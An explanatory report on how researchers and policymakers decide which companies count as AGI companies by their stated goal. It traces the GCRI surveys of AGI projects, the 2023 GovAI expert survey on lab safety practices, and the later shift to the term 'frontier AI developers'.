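# Which AI companies count as AGI companies: the stated-goal criterion and its use in governance

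## What the stated-goal criterion is and how to apply it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It has no agreed definition, and people dispute whether it already exists, but several companies have publicly said that they aim to build it. Researchers, campaigners and some legislators group these companies together as AGI companies, or AGI labs in older papers. The usual rule is that an organisation is an AGI company if it has publicly said that it aims to build AGI. This rule can be called the stated-goal criterion because it relies on what organisations declare.

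These companies are singled out because of the risks they may pose. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), who define AGI in almost the same words as above, warned in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that companies pursuing this goal may develop and deploy systems that pose particularly significant risks. A declared aim is also useful as evidence because outsiders can read it years before there is a finished system to test. When AGI was a fringe interest, few organisations said they were pursuing it, so a list was easy to draw up. By October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) described AGI as a rallying cry for the leading laboratories and increasingly the stated goal of technology companies in the United States and China.

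### What AGI and superintelligence mean

The term "AGI" goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces his definition of AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in practically any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The name spread from a separate coinage. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it when Goertzel needed a title for a book. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

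Many definitions of AGI compare a machine's cognitive abilities with a person's. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. Physical skills are not counted. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison with humans, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

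Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work AI does or the money it makes. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and METR lists other definitions that set the threshold at $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Hendrycks and colleagues separate AGI from such measures because a narrow product, such as the iPhone, can also earn billions.

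Whether current AI systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without data on whether AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another reader might reach a different verdict on one or two. Newer and stronger models have not ended the disagreement. In September 2026 the science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that AGI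 had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar definition, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence. Musser distinguishes the two by treating generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate. The distinction matters less for the stated-goal criterion because, by these definitions, superintelligence is more than AGI. A company that sets out to build superintelligence has therefore set out to build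 at least AGI, even if it never uses that term.

### What to settle before applying the criterion

Companies state their goals in many places, and it is not obvious whose statements should count as the whole organisation's. A charter is deliberate and meant to last. A chief executive may go further in an interview than the company would in writing, and a research unit may pursue AGI inside a parent company that mostly sells something else. METR's overview says that several companies have stated intentions to build AGI, and it cites four sources of different kinds: a company charter, a blog post by researchers at Google DeepMind, a news story about Elon Musk's plans for a new company, and a developer's profile page on a model-sharing website.

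Securities filings are the most formal evidence of a company's stated goal. Companies listed in the United States file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), false or incomplete disclosure in them can lead to enforcement action, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. Very few companies would qualify on this evidence. *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), by the investment-advice firm The Motley Fool, reports that 437 of 515 large listed companies mentioned AI in annual reports filed in 2026, but only Meta used AGI-related language. A broader search, which also covered quarterly reports and press releases filed since January 2023, found 29 companies of all sizes that used such language. Mentioning AGI does not establish that a company aims to build it,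 and the count includes companies that discuss AGI as a risk to their business. Privately held companies normally file no annual reports of this kind, so a rule that accepted only securities filings would miss them even if their founders often spoke of AGI.

The result also depends on which terms are searched for. The Motley Fool searched for "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "superintelligent" and "artificial superintelligence", so it would have missed a company that promised only "human-level AI". The verb matters too, because a company can mention AGI without aiming to build it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stated an aim when he wrote in a July 2025 earnings release that he was excited to build "personal superintelligence". Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, posted in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", just after OpenAI had released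 a new model. His post describes the state of the technology and does not commit Nvidia to any goal.

Governments can also change what the terms mean. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, so it includes a film recommender. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) names Nvidia among the companies leading the same relabelling. A firm that announces work on "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean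 only ordinary AI. Giella notes that the technology industry typically writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the president writes it as two capitalised words, which helps somewhat in reading a press release but can't be heard in a spoken interview.

A list based on stated goals can also become outdated. Of the 29 companies that The Motley Fool found, 21 first used AGI language after June 2025, so a list compiled from filings in the middle of that year would have included only eight. A company may also drop a phrase from its website, or a new chief executive may stop using it, so someone has to decide whether an aim lapses after a certain time or stands until the company retracts it. Taken strictly, the criterion would also exclude an organisation that believes it has already built AGI, since it no longer aims to build it, but removing the organisation for that reason would be odd.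 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI in September 2026 that he personally thought "we're there", though AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Huang specified a definition or a test.

The criterion as worded requires no activity, so anyone can meet it by stating the goal on a website. A user of the criterion may also want evidence of work toward the goal, such as a research staff or a trained model, and then has to specify how much is enough.

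### Three ways to read it

This report uses three labels, none of them standard in the literature, for the main ways of handling these choices. On the *literal reading*, an organisation meets the criterion only if it names AGI as its aim. On the *equivalent-aim reading*, it can state any aim that fits the definition of AGI, such as superintelligence or a plain description of human-level ability. The *conduct test* ignores statements and classifies organisations by what they do, for example by whether they train very large general models. It is an alternative to the stated-goal criterion, but people mix the two. For example, Schuett and colleagues defined AGI labs by their stated goal and then added Microsoft and Meta because those companies did similar research.

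Three invented companies show how the classification depends on the test used. Alder has eight employees, sells a scheduling app that runs on another firm's model, and says on its website that its mission is to build AGI. Birch's charter commits it to building software that can do any intellectual work a person can do, but its managers avoid the term AGI and its models are modest in size. Cedar's managers talk only about useful office tools, but Cedar trains some of the largest general models in the world. Only Alder is an AGI company on the literal reading. Alder and Birch both count on the equivalent-aim reading, and only Cedar counts under the conduct test.

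### Rival yardsticks, and a standard for judging them

A rule that doesn't rely on company statements can use training compute, revenue or model capability instead. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a rule can cover every developer above a certain count. A revenue threshold works the same way and singles out companies large enough to afford compliance. Model capability is closest to the actual concern, which is what a system can do, but measuring it requires tests that people trust, and AGI Society notes that no generally accepted test exists for AGI. Rules of this kind usually apply to *frontier developers*, the developers of the most capable general models, regardless of their stated goals.

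Comparing such rules requires a standard, and the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) provides one in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. He draws six requirements for a legal definition from general principles of European Union and United States law.

| Requirement | What it means | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusion | The definition leaves out cases that do not need regulation, given the rule's purpose | Proportionality |
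| No under-inclusion | The definition covers every case that the rule ought to cover | Effectiveness |
| Precision | It is possible to determine clearly whether a case falls under the definition | Legal certainty; the US doctrine against vague laws |
| Understandability | The definition follows ordinary usage, and people without expert knowledge can in principle apply it | Legal certainty; the US doctrine against vague laws |
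| Practicability | Deciding a case takes little effort and only information that is typically available | Good legislative practice |
| Flexibility | The definition leaves room for technical change | Good legislative practice |

Schuett wrote about what a regulation covers and set aside the question of whom it covers, which he thought difficult enough to deserve its own paper. His requirements can be applied to that question fairly easily because he framed them for legal definitions in general. They matter more for legislation than for research, since wrongly including one company makes a survey's total slightly wrong but can lead a court to strike down a law.

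Schuett concluded that existing definitions of "AI" are highly over-inclusive and vague for use as legal terms. He anticipated the objection that courts often deal with imprecise language, and replied that vagueness is a matter of degree and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. He also doubted that any definition of general intelligence could meet the requirements for a legal definition, and suggested that legislators instead define capabilities that might lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance.

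The literal reading avoids this doubt because it only requires finding the term "AGI" in a company's statement of its aims, not knowing what AGI is. This makes it precise and easy to apply, but the companies write the evidence themselves, and one that dislikes its classification can edit its website. Aguilera Briones makes a similar complaint about definitions of AGI that come from firms with a stake in the verdict, and compares them to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. The equivalent-aim reading makes it harder for a company to escape classification by using a synonym, but it brings the vagueness back. A company that promises to automate most paid work has stated AGI as its aim by an economic definition but perhaps not by a cognitive one, so somebody must choose which definition to use. The conduct test is harder to evade by rewording, but outsiders often cannot see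 how a company trains its models, and a threshold that identifies a very large model one year may identify a mid-sized one soon after.

Schuett recommends combining several elements in one definition, which makes it narrower and more precise. For developers, that might mean requiring both a declared aim and large-scale training. Such a rule would probably be right to exclude Alder, but it would also exclude Birch and Cedar. A rule requiring at least one of the two would include Cedar, but also Alder.

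## The 2017 and 2020 surveys that counted AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made the first systematic attempts to list everyone trying to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Seth Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects, most of them in universities or companies. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated and widened the search, and found 72. It counted projects rather than companies, so its list includes DeepMind as a project of Google, alongside code repositories that seem to be one person's hobby.

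The three authors wanted a complete list because the debate about AGI policy had little empirical basis. Writers had proposed treaties, national regulators and university review boards, but nobody had checked which countries and institutions were doing the work. Earlier surveys had compared technical designs and covered only selected examples. Fitzgerald and colleagues also cite a game-theoretic model in which a race to build AGI becomes riskier as more projects compete, so the number of projects could itself matter. They recorded seven attributes of each project: its type of institution, country, size, military connections, goals for AGI, attention to safety, and whether it published its code.

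### How the authors found and sorted projects

For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues searched Google, Google Scholar, LinkedIn, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They also checked three years of the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, older surveys, and suggestions from readers of the 2017 report. They used only public information, searched mainly in English, and did most of the work between June and September 2020.

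A project counted as active if it had made some visible update within a three-year period, which for the 2020 list meant 2018 to 2020. A project that had publicly disbanded in 2019 therefore still counted. A blog post or a change to a website was enough, even if it showed no technical progress, because a project might be doing its research in private.

They put everything they found into one of five categories. "Narrow AI" in the table means AI built for particular tasks.

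| Category | What it contains | Number in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Active AGI projects | Projects that worked toward building AGI at some point in 2018–2020 | 72 |
| Inactive AGI projects | Projects active in 2015–2017 but not later, about which there was something new to record | 5 |
| Other notable projects | Other inactive projects; work on hardware, tools or safety for AGI; selected narrow AI groups, including those at large technology companies | 69 |
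| Other projects | Projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of it | 39 |
| Not worth including | Whatever else the search turned up | Not stated |

To be in the first category, a project had to either "identify as AGI" or do research "to build something that is considered to be AGI, human-level intelligence, or superintelligence". The first condition is close to the literal reading of the stated-goal criterion. The second is looser than the equivalent-aim reading because it leaves open whose judgment counts, and in practice the authors used their own. For example, they treated computer emulations of brains as a type of AGI, so they included Blue Brain, a Swiss project whose stated goal was to simulate a mouse brain. They also included ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University, a theory of human cognition and a software framework for simulating it.

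The authors were stricter about deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. They excluded projects that did only deep learning unless those projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. This was mainly because there was too much deep learning research for three people to examine project by project, and including all of it would have obscured the other results and shown only that many people were doing deep learning. Experts also disagreed about whether the technique could lead to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not take a side, but they acknowledged that if it could, the field would look "substantially different from the picture painted in this paper".

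As a result, the survey relied on stated goals more in some fields than in others. A brain simulation project could qualify because of what its researchers were building, but a neural-network group had to say it was pursuing AGI. This was a reasonable shortcut for a small team with a few months to do the work. But the field where the survey relied most on stated goals later produced today's large language models.

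### Why the count rose from 45 to 72

GCRI counted 45 AGI projects in 30 countries in its 2017 survey and 72 projects in 37 countries in its 2020 survey. Nearly all of the increase came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues recounted 2017 with the newer method, they found that at least 70 projects in 36 countries had been active that year. Between 2017 and 2020, 13 of these projects became inactive and 15 new ones started, which gives 72.

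Most of the increase from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020 came from searching more databases. The 2020 list has 39 projects that Baum had not found in 2017. Of these, 25 came from Crunchbase or GitHub, which he had not searched, and one came from a reader. Without those 26, the 2020 total would have been 46. Six projects could not have been found in 2017 because they were active but had no public website until later. The 2020 survey treats 72 as a lower bound because a similar number of projects might have been hidden that year.

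The total rose from 45 projects to 72 between the two surveys, but the same four were classed as large in both years: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium. Of the 39 projects added in 2020, 25 were small (roughly five or fewer full-time staff) and none had more than about 30 staff, so Baum seems to have found all the larger projects in 2017. The largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that policymakers might do well to focus on the larger ones, in which case the exact total would matter little.

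Searching mainly in English is a more serious weakness, since it could hide large projects as well as small ones. The search found only five projects based in China. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, refers to earlier studies that used public claims to identify scientists in China pursuing "General Purpose AI". Those studies used much the same criterion, but they looked for a Chinese term that an English keyword search would miss.

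### Claims without activity

The 39 entries in the "other projects" category show that a criterion anyone can meet by using a word can include projects with no clear public sign of AGI research. Most were small companies or code repositories whose profiles mentioned "AGI" or "superintelligence". One was a checkers program that its creator had tagged as AGI on GitHub. Another, PeakPerformance, advertised a computing framework using AGI on its Crunchbase profile, but its website did not work. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that some of these projects used the term to attract attention or rank higher in search results, which they took as a sign that AGI had become a valuable brand. But they allowed that some might be doing real AGI research without showing it publicly.

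By keeping these entries out of the main count, the authors added an activity requirement to the stated-goal criterion. Alder, the invented scheduling-app company from the first section, would probably have been among the 39. The authors did not say how much activity was enough, though, and similar products could be classified differently. Kimera, a company in Oregon, had presented its software Nigel in 2016 as the first commercially deployable AGI technology, and press coverage described Nigel as a personal assistant similar to Siri and Alexa. The authors counted it as an active AGI project. AI Machine also claimed that its assistant, Lisa, was based on AGI, but the authors put Lisa among the claims without activity. They called their method interpretive and said that other researchers might read the same evidence differently.

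### What the surveys mean by "stated goals"

In the surveys, "stated goals", one of the seven attributes, means what a project wants AGI for, not whether it wants to build AGI. The codes are benefiting humanity, advancing knowledge, making a profit, benefiting animals, protecting ecosystems, and transhumanism (benefiting enhanced humans or machines, possibly including the AGI itself). A project can have several of these codes, or be "unspecified" if the authors found no clear statement.

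Mind Simulation, a Russian company, said that its main goal was to achieve general artificial intelligence, which clearly meets the stated-goal criterion. The 2020 survey nevertheless coded its stated goals as "unspecified" because the company had not said what the AGI was meant to achieve. The survey gave 18 of the 72 projects this code, which does not mean that they had no declared interest in AGI.

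The results for this attribute are still relevant because they suggest how far to trust what organisations say about themselves. The 2020 survey found 38 projects that said they wanted to benefit humanity and 26 that wanted to advance knowledge. Only three stated a profit goal, although 45 of the projects were in for-profit corporations. GCRI presumes that many of the others seek profit too. Fitzgerald and colleagues also warned that some projects might pursue selfish ends while appearing responsible in public. If companies describe their motives selectively, they may also say more or less about their AGI plans depending on the audience.

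### How the authors classified particular organisations

OpenAI clearly passes on the literal reading. Its website's tagline was "Discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence", and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019 explicitly to develop AGI. DeepMind was nearly as clear. Its researchers wrote that they worked from the premise that AI needs to be general, and that they wanted systems that could learn to solve any complex problem without being taught how. That wording passes on the equivalent-aim reading.

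Xephor Solutions qualified just as easily. This small Austrian company sold products for finance, marketing, healthcare and security, and said its mission was to create the most sophisticated AGI in the world. The evidence for its entry is the company's website and its LinkedIn and Crunchbase profiles, with no research papers. The list records only whether a project qualifies, so it counts Xephor and DeepMind equally.

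The evidence for two Chinese companies was weaker. Tencent's AI Lab did not list AGI among the research interests on its website. But in 2019 its program beat top players of *Honor of Kings*, a popular online battle game, and Tencent said the program would ultimately help it advance toward AGI. That remark is the only sign of AGI work in the survey's entry on Tencent. Baidu's research group had claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI. AGI no longer seemed to be a major theme there by 2020, but the claim was recent enough to count under the three-year rule.

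Google Brain is the most important group the authors left out. It was Google's other large AI research group, separate from DeepMind, and its researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI research. The authors noted this collaboration but excluded Google Brain as "not sufficiently focused on AGI" because they judged that it mainly did machine learning. This followed from their rule, since Google Brain was a deep learning group that had not declared AGI as its aim. But the rule also gave a single remark more weight in classifying Tencent than it gave joint AGI research in classifying Google Brain.

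The authors also searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found none. They thought this notable, given how much money these companies had. They mentioned Apple's reputation for secrecy and said the company might be working on AGI without any public sign. The findings on Alibaba and Amazon soon became outdated, since both companies have since taken up the term AGI.

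The Salesforce case raised the question of whose goal counts. The company's AI project, Einstein, supported its customer-service software, but its chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly hoped to build AGI. The authors left Einstein out because they found no AGI research there. They also excluded Covariant, a robotics company, because they didn't have enough information to establish that it did AGI research, although its co-founder Peter Chen had said that it was trying to work out how to build general AI for robots.

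Tencent and Salesforce can reasonably be distinguished because Tencent had linked one of its own systems to AGI, whereas Socher had expressed a personal ambition with no visible connection to Salesforce's product, Einstein. But the authors never stated this distinction as a rule, and someone who gave more weight to the views of senior staff could have included Einstein.

### The list in hindsight

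Of the 45 projects that Baum found in 2017, 12 were already inactive by the end of 2020, so a place on the list was not a reliable sign that a project would last. Some had depended on a single professor who retired or took another job. Maluuba, a Canadian company that wanted to "solve" AGI, dissolved after Microsoft bought it, and its staff joined Microsoft's own researchers.

Several projects on the 2020 list counted as active under the three-year rule even though they were already in trouble when the list was compiled. Uber had shut down its AI Labs during the COVID-19 pandemic. Astrum, a Canadian start-up that aimed to build AGI within a decade, may have had no full-time employees left after its founder took a job at another company. Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions had dissolved its Irish company in March 2020, although its founder was still working on the project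 under the same name.

Whether these entries count as over-inclusion depends on what the list is for. A researcher who wants a full picture of the field loses almost nothing by including Astrum. A law that required every listed project to hire safety auditors would burden it needlessly or, more likely, be unenforceable because the company has no staff. Setting a minimum size would remove most such cases. Of the 72 projects, 53 were in the two smallest size classes, which had no more than about 15 full-time staff.

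The 2020 survey made the opposite error when it excluded Google Brain, which had already made one of the most important contributions to general-purpose AI. In 2017, researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in Google had published the transformer, the neural-network design on which developers later built large language models. OpenAI used it for GPT-3, which it released in mid-2020, just as Fitzgerald and colleagues were collecting their data. In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, one of the best-known AGI developers. A conduct test would have been more likely to include Google Brain, because its research was public. But the same test would have included many other deep learning groups, and in 2020 it was hard to know which of them would matter.

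The omission would have done less harm than it might seem. Google was on the list anyway because it owned DeepMind, so a regulator who held parent companies responsible would also have reached Google Brain, though one who went project by project would have missed it. The choice between these approaches makes no difference for Amazon and Alibaba, since no AGI project had been found at either company.

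Fitzgerald and colleagues were describing the work that was publicly visible in 2020, not predicting who would build AGI, so it would be unfair to read their survey as a failed forecast. They wrote that a project's ability to build AGI was arguably more important than its size, but that published statements were a poor way to judge ability. They therefore used size as a rough substitute and warned that it could mislead. In their view, even a good measure of ability might not have identified the first project to succeed, because that could be a small, underfunded group that got lucky. They also recommended further research into whether AGI could come from deep learning.

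## The 2023 expert survey that defined an AGI lab

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had used the stated-goal criterion to describe a field, and three years after its second survey, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, used it to decide who should follow a set of safety practices. In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked experts what "AGI labs" should do. They defined AGI labs as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also included Microsoft and Meta because these companies did similar research, such as training very large models.

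The authors described how safety practices can become law: companies try things out, best practices emerge, these inform standard-setting bodies, and legislators adopt the standards. They mainly wanted to help best practices emerge, but thought their findings could also inform the later steps. A category chosen for a survey could therefore end up in a statute, and a borderline company would then have good reason to contest it.

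### Why the definition needed a conduct test

The survey counted Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs based on what they did, without requiring that they aim to build AGI. A definition based on goals alone would have left both companies outside the recommendations. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, a paper from the same month, Schuett (2023) explained why such companies needed to be included. If they continued to train very large models, many of the same risks would emerge whether or not they had stated the goal of building AGI. He also thought that they might become more focused on AGI over time.

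The combined rule covers any organisation that either states the goal or does similar research. That includes the invented company Cedar from the first section, but also Alder, a scheduling-app company with eight employees, so on paper Alder should appoint a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an independent audit team. The paper surely wasn't meant to cover companies like Alder, since all its examples were well-known developers, but it set no minimum size and did not say how large a "very large" model had to be. It also included Anthropic, which did not use the term "AGI" in public, because people generally believed that the company was pursuing that goal.

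In *New Survey*, a June 2023 summary on GovAI's website, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that by "AGI labs" they "primarily" meant organisations with the stated goal of building AGI. The word "primarily" makes this description more accurate, because two of the five named labs qualified in another way.

Using one name for two tests also led to an error. Schuett and colleagues wrote that AGI labs did not seem to have internal audit teams, which check a company's risk management independently of its senior managers and report to the board. Yet Schuett found, from documents that publicly traded companies must file in the United States, that Microsoft and Meta both seemed to have such teams. The claim fitted only the three companies named for their goal. In his own paper, Schuett avoided the problem by using "AGI labs" only for those three and saying that his advice might also apply to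 companies such as Microsoft and Meta.

### What the experts agreed on

Of the 92 experts invited from AGI labs, universities, think tanks and other organisations, 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The invitees were chosen for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, not at random. Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one listed Anthropic. None listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone from the two added companies, Microsoft and Meta, took part.

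Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Twenty of the statements were optional, and half of the respondents finished within 11 minutes. For the average statement, 85.2% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% on seven statements, including those calling for pre-deployment risk assessments, third-party audits of models, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. The only statement without majority agreement was that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models.

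The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with selected statements, and the mean rating in each of the three main groups.

| What AGI labs should do | Agreed | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying powerful models | 98% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 98% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
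| Have an internal audit team | 86% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 78% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 73% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models | 59% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 42% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Across all statements, the authors reported a mean of 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. They took this to suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly, but warned that the sample included only 13 academics and 13 people from civil society. Averaging the paper's results for each of the 50 statements also gives about 1.4 for both lab staff and academics, so the difference between them may not be real. Lab staff supported the two practices in the table that involve a state actor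 less than academics did, although no difference on any individual statement was statistically significant.

High agreement with the practices is weak evidence that the authors had defined the category well. They did not ask respondents whether Microsoft and Meta belonged in it, or whether other developers should follow the same practices. Every respondent saw the same label, so the results cannot show whether support would have changed if the statements had been about "developers of very large models". The authors also suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, since people can support audits without agreeing on who should carry them out or how.

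The statements gave no dates either. The authors acknowledged that some respondents might have read them as advice for the present and others as advice for when labs approach AGI. This leaves unclear whether a duty that depends on a company's goal would begin when the company announces the goal or only when it is close to reaching it. At a workshop the authors held during the survey, participants listed the lack of agreed definitions of "AGI" and "general-purpose AI" among the obstacles to creating best practices.

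### The case for attaching duties to a goal

Schuett and colleagues focused on AGI labs mainly because of risk, as the first section described, but they also saw a gap in existing work. Other groups were already preparing guidance for developers of "general-purpose AI systems" or "foundation models", which are models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Schuett and colleagues knew of no independent effort to create best practices for organisations trying to build AGI. They also thought it plausible that British regulation would contain provisions for such organisations, because the government had said it took the long-term risk of AGI seriously.

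Two months later, Koessler and Schuett (2023) linked companies' duties more directly to the goal of building AGI. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, they argued that companies with this goal need to drastically improve their risk management because of growing concerns that AGI would pose catastrophic risks.

The rest of the case is a reconstruction and does not appear in this form in the survey paper. Some of the 50 practices, such as assessing risks before training a model, are useful only if a company adopts them early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) likewise argued that people should be able to determine whether a rule covers a model before anyone develops it. A declared goal can meet this requirement even before a company has bought any computer chips. For example, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal audit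 for a government-led project aiming to build AGI. Until such a project trains a model, its aim is the main thing that identifies it. But a goal declared this early can also be a weak signal, as GCRI's long list of tiny AGI projects showed.

Public statements are also easy to check. Anyone can read a company's charter, whereas a regulator may need confidential records to find out how the company trained a model. This advantage disappears when people repeat claims from other papers without checking the companies' original statements. The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* repeated the claim that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the stated goal of building AGI, but its author admitted to not having immediately found primary sources for it. A longer search would have turned up OpenAI's charter, which was already public.

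Another argument for using stated goals is responsibility. A company that announces an aim it considers risky has chosen to take that risk, so it has little reason to object when others ask how it will manage it. OpenAI accepted something like this in a statement reproduced in *ai labs statements on governance*, which called for "public standards about when an AGI effort should stop a training run". But a rule based on stated goals discourages openness. If two companies carried out identical training runs, the rule would apply only to the one that had been open about its purpose, giving that company an incentive to change its mission statement. Adding companies by conduct removes much of this incentive for large developers, but it also makes the stated goal less important in deciding who is covered.

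Schuett and colleagues raised the best objection themselves when they noted that most of the practices "are not inherently about AGI labs" and might be relevant to other organisations that develop increasingly general-purpose systems. The survey's wording supports this. Fifteen of the 50 statements mention powerful models or powerful AI systems, while only four mention AGI outside the phrase "AGI labs". If a model needs an audit because it is powerful, any developer of a powerful model should have to commission one, whether or not that developer aims to build AGI.

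A few duties depend on the goal of building AGI. One of the four statements that mention AGI is that labs should say publicly how much risk they are willing to take in developing it. Respondents suggested other duties, such as writing a plan for what the lab would do with an AGI, and having a way to switch to narrower products if building AGI safely proved impossible. Two respondents proposed a merge-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with another project that is close to AGI and help it instead. These duties would make little sense for a company that wasn't trying to build AGI, however large its models were. The stated-goal criterion therefore seems well suited to the few duties about the goal itself, but it is only a rough proxy when the duty concerns a model's power.

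### From "AGI labs" to "frontier AI developers"

In July 2023, Koessler and Schuett kept the stated goal and dropped the conduct test. They cited the survey for their definition of an AGI company as one with the stated goal of building AGI, but did not add Microsoft and Meta. They then reviewed ten risk assessment techniques used in industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. One is the Delphi technique, which collects and combines expert forecasts. A company could use it for any powerful model, whether or not it plans to build AGI. Koessler and Schuett did not always stick to their narrower definition. They cited work by Microsoft as an example of earlier research from "AGI companies", although they had left out the rule under which Microsoft counted as one.

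Anderljung and Schuett had both worked on the survey, but in a paper with other co-authors they instead proposed duties for developers of "frontier AI models", meaning highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They and their co-authors chose this definition to tie regulation to its purpose, but acknowledged the drawback that someone has to judge whether a model might be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply to it.

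For this reason, some of them preferred to define frontier development as development that aims at novel and broad capabilities. This definition also depends on aims, but a regulator would look for them in the plans for a model, such as a plan to use more training compute than any existing system, rather than in the company's mission statement. The authors compared their options with Schuett's 2019 requirements for legal definitions and found that none fully met them. They thought any definition would probably be over-inclusive.

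Schuett later changed the label in the internal audit paper too. The October 2024 version is titled *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The original addressed organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, whereas the new version identifies developers by the models they build and mentions AGI only as a related term. The main recommendation stayed the same, but the argument for it now starts from problems with frontier models, such as the unpredictable emergence of dangerous capabilities and the rapid spread of models. Anderljung and colleagues had based their case for regulation on the same problems.

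Policymakers' vocabulary probably encouraged the change. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, "frontier AI" was the main term at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and "general-purpose AI" became a central category in the European Union's AI Act. Researchers who wanted officials to use their work had good reason to adopt these terms. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* warned that many people found "AGI" off-putting because it sounded like science fiction, and that others saw it as marketing hype.

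Two later papers kept the newer label. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses requiring "frontier AI developers" to assess risks and adopt safety and security measures, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) develops the audit proposal further.

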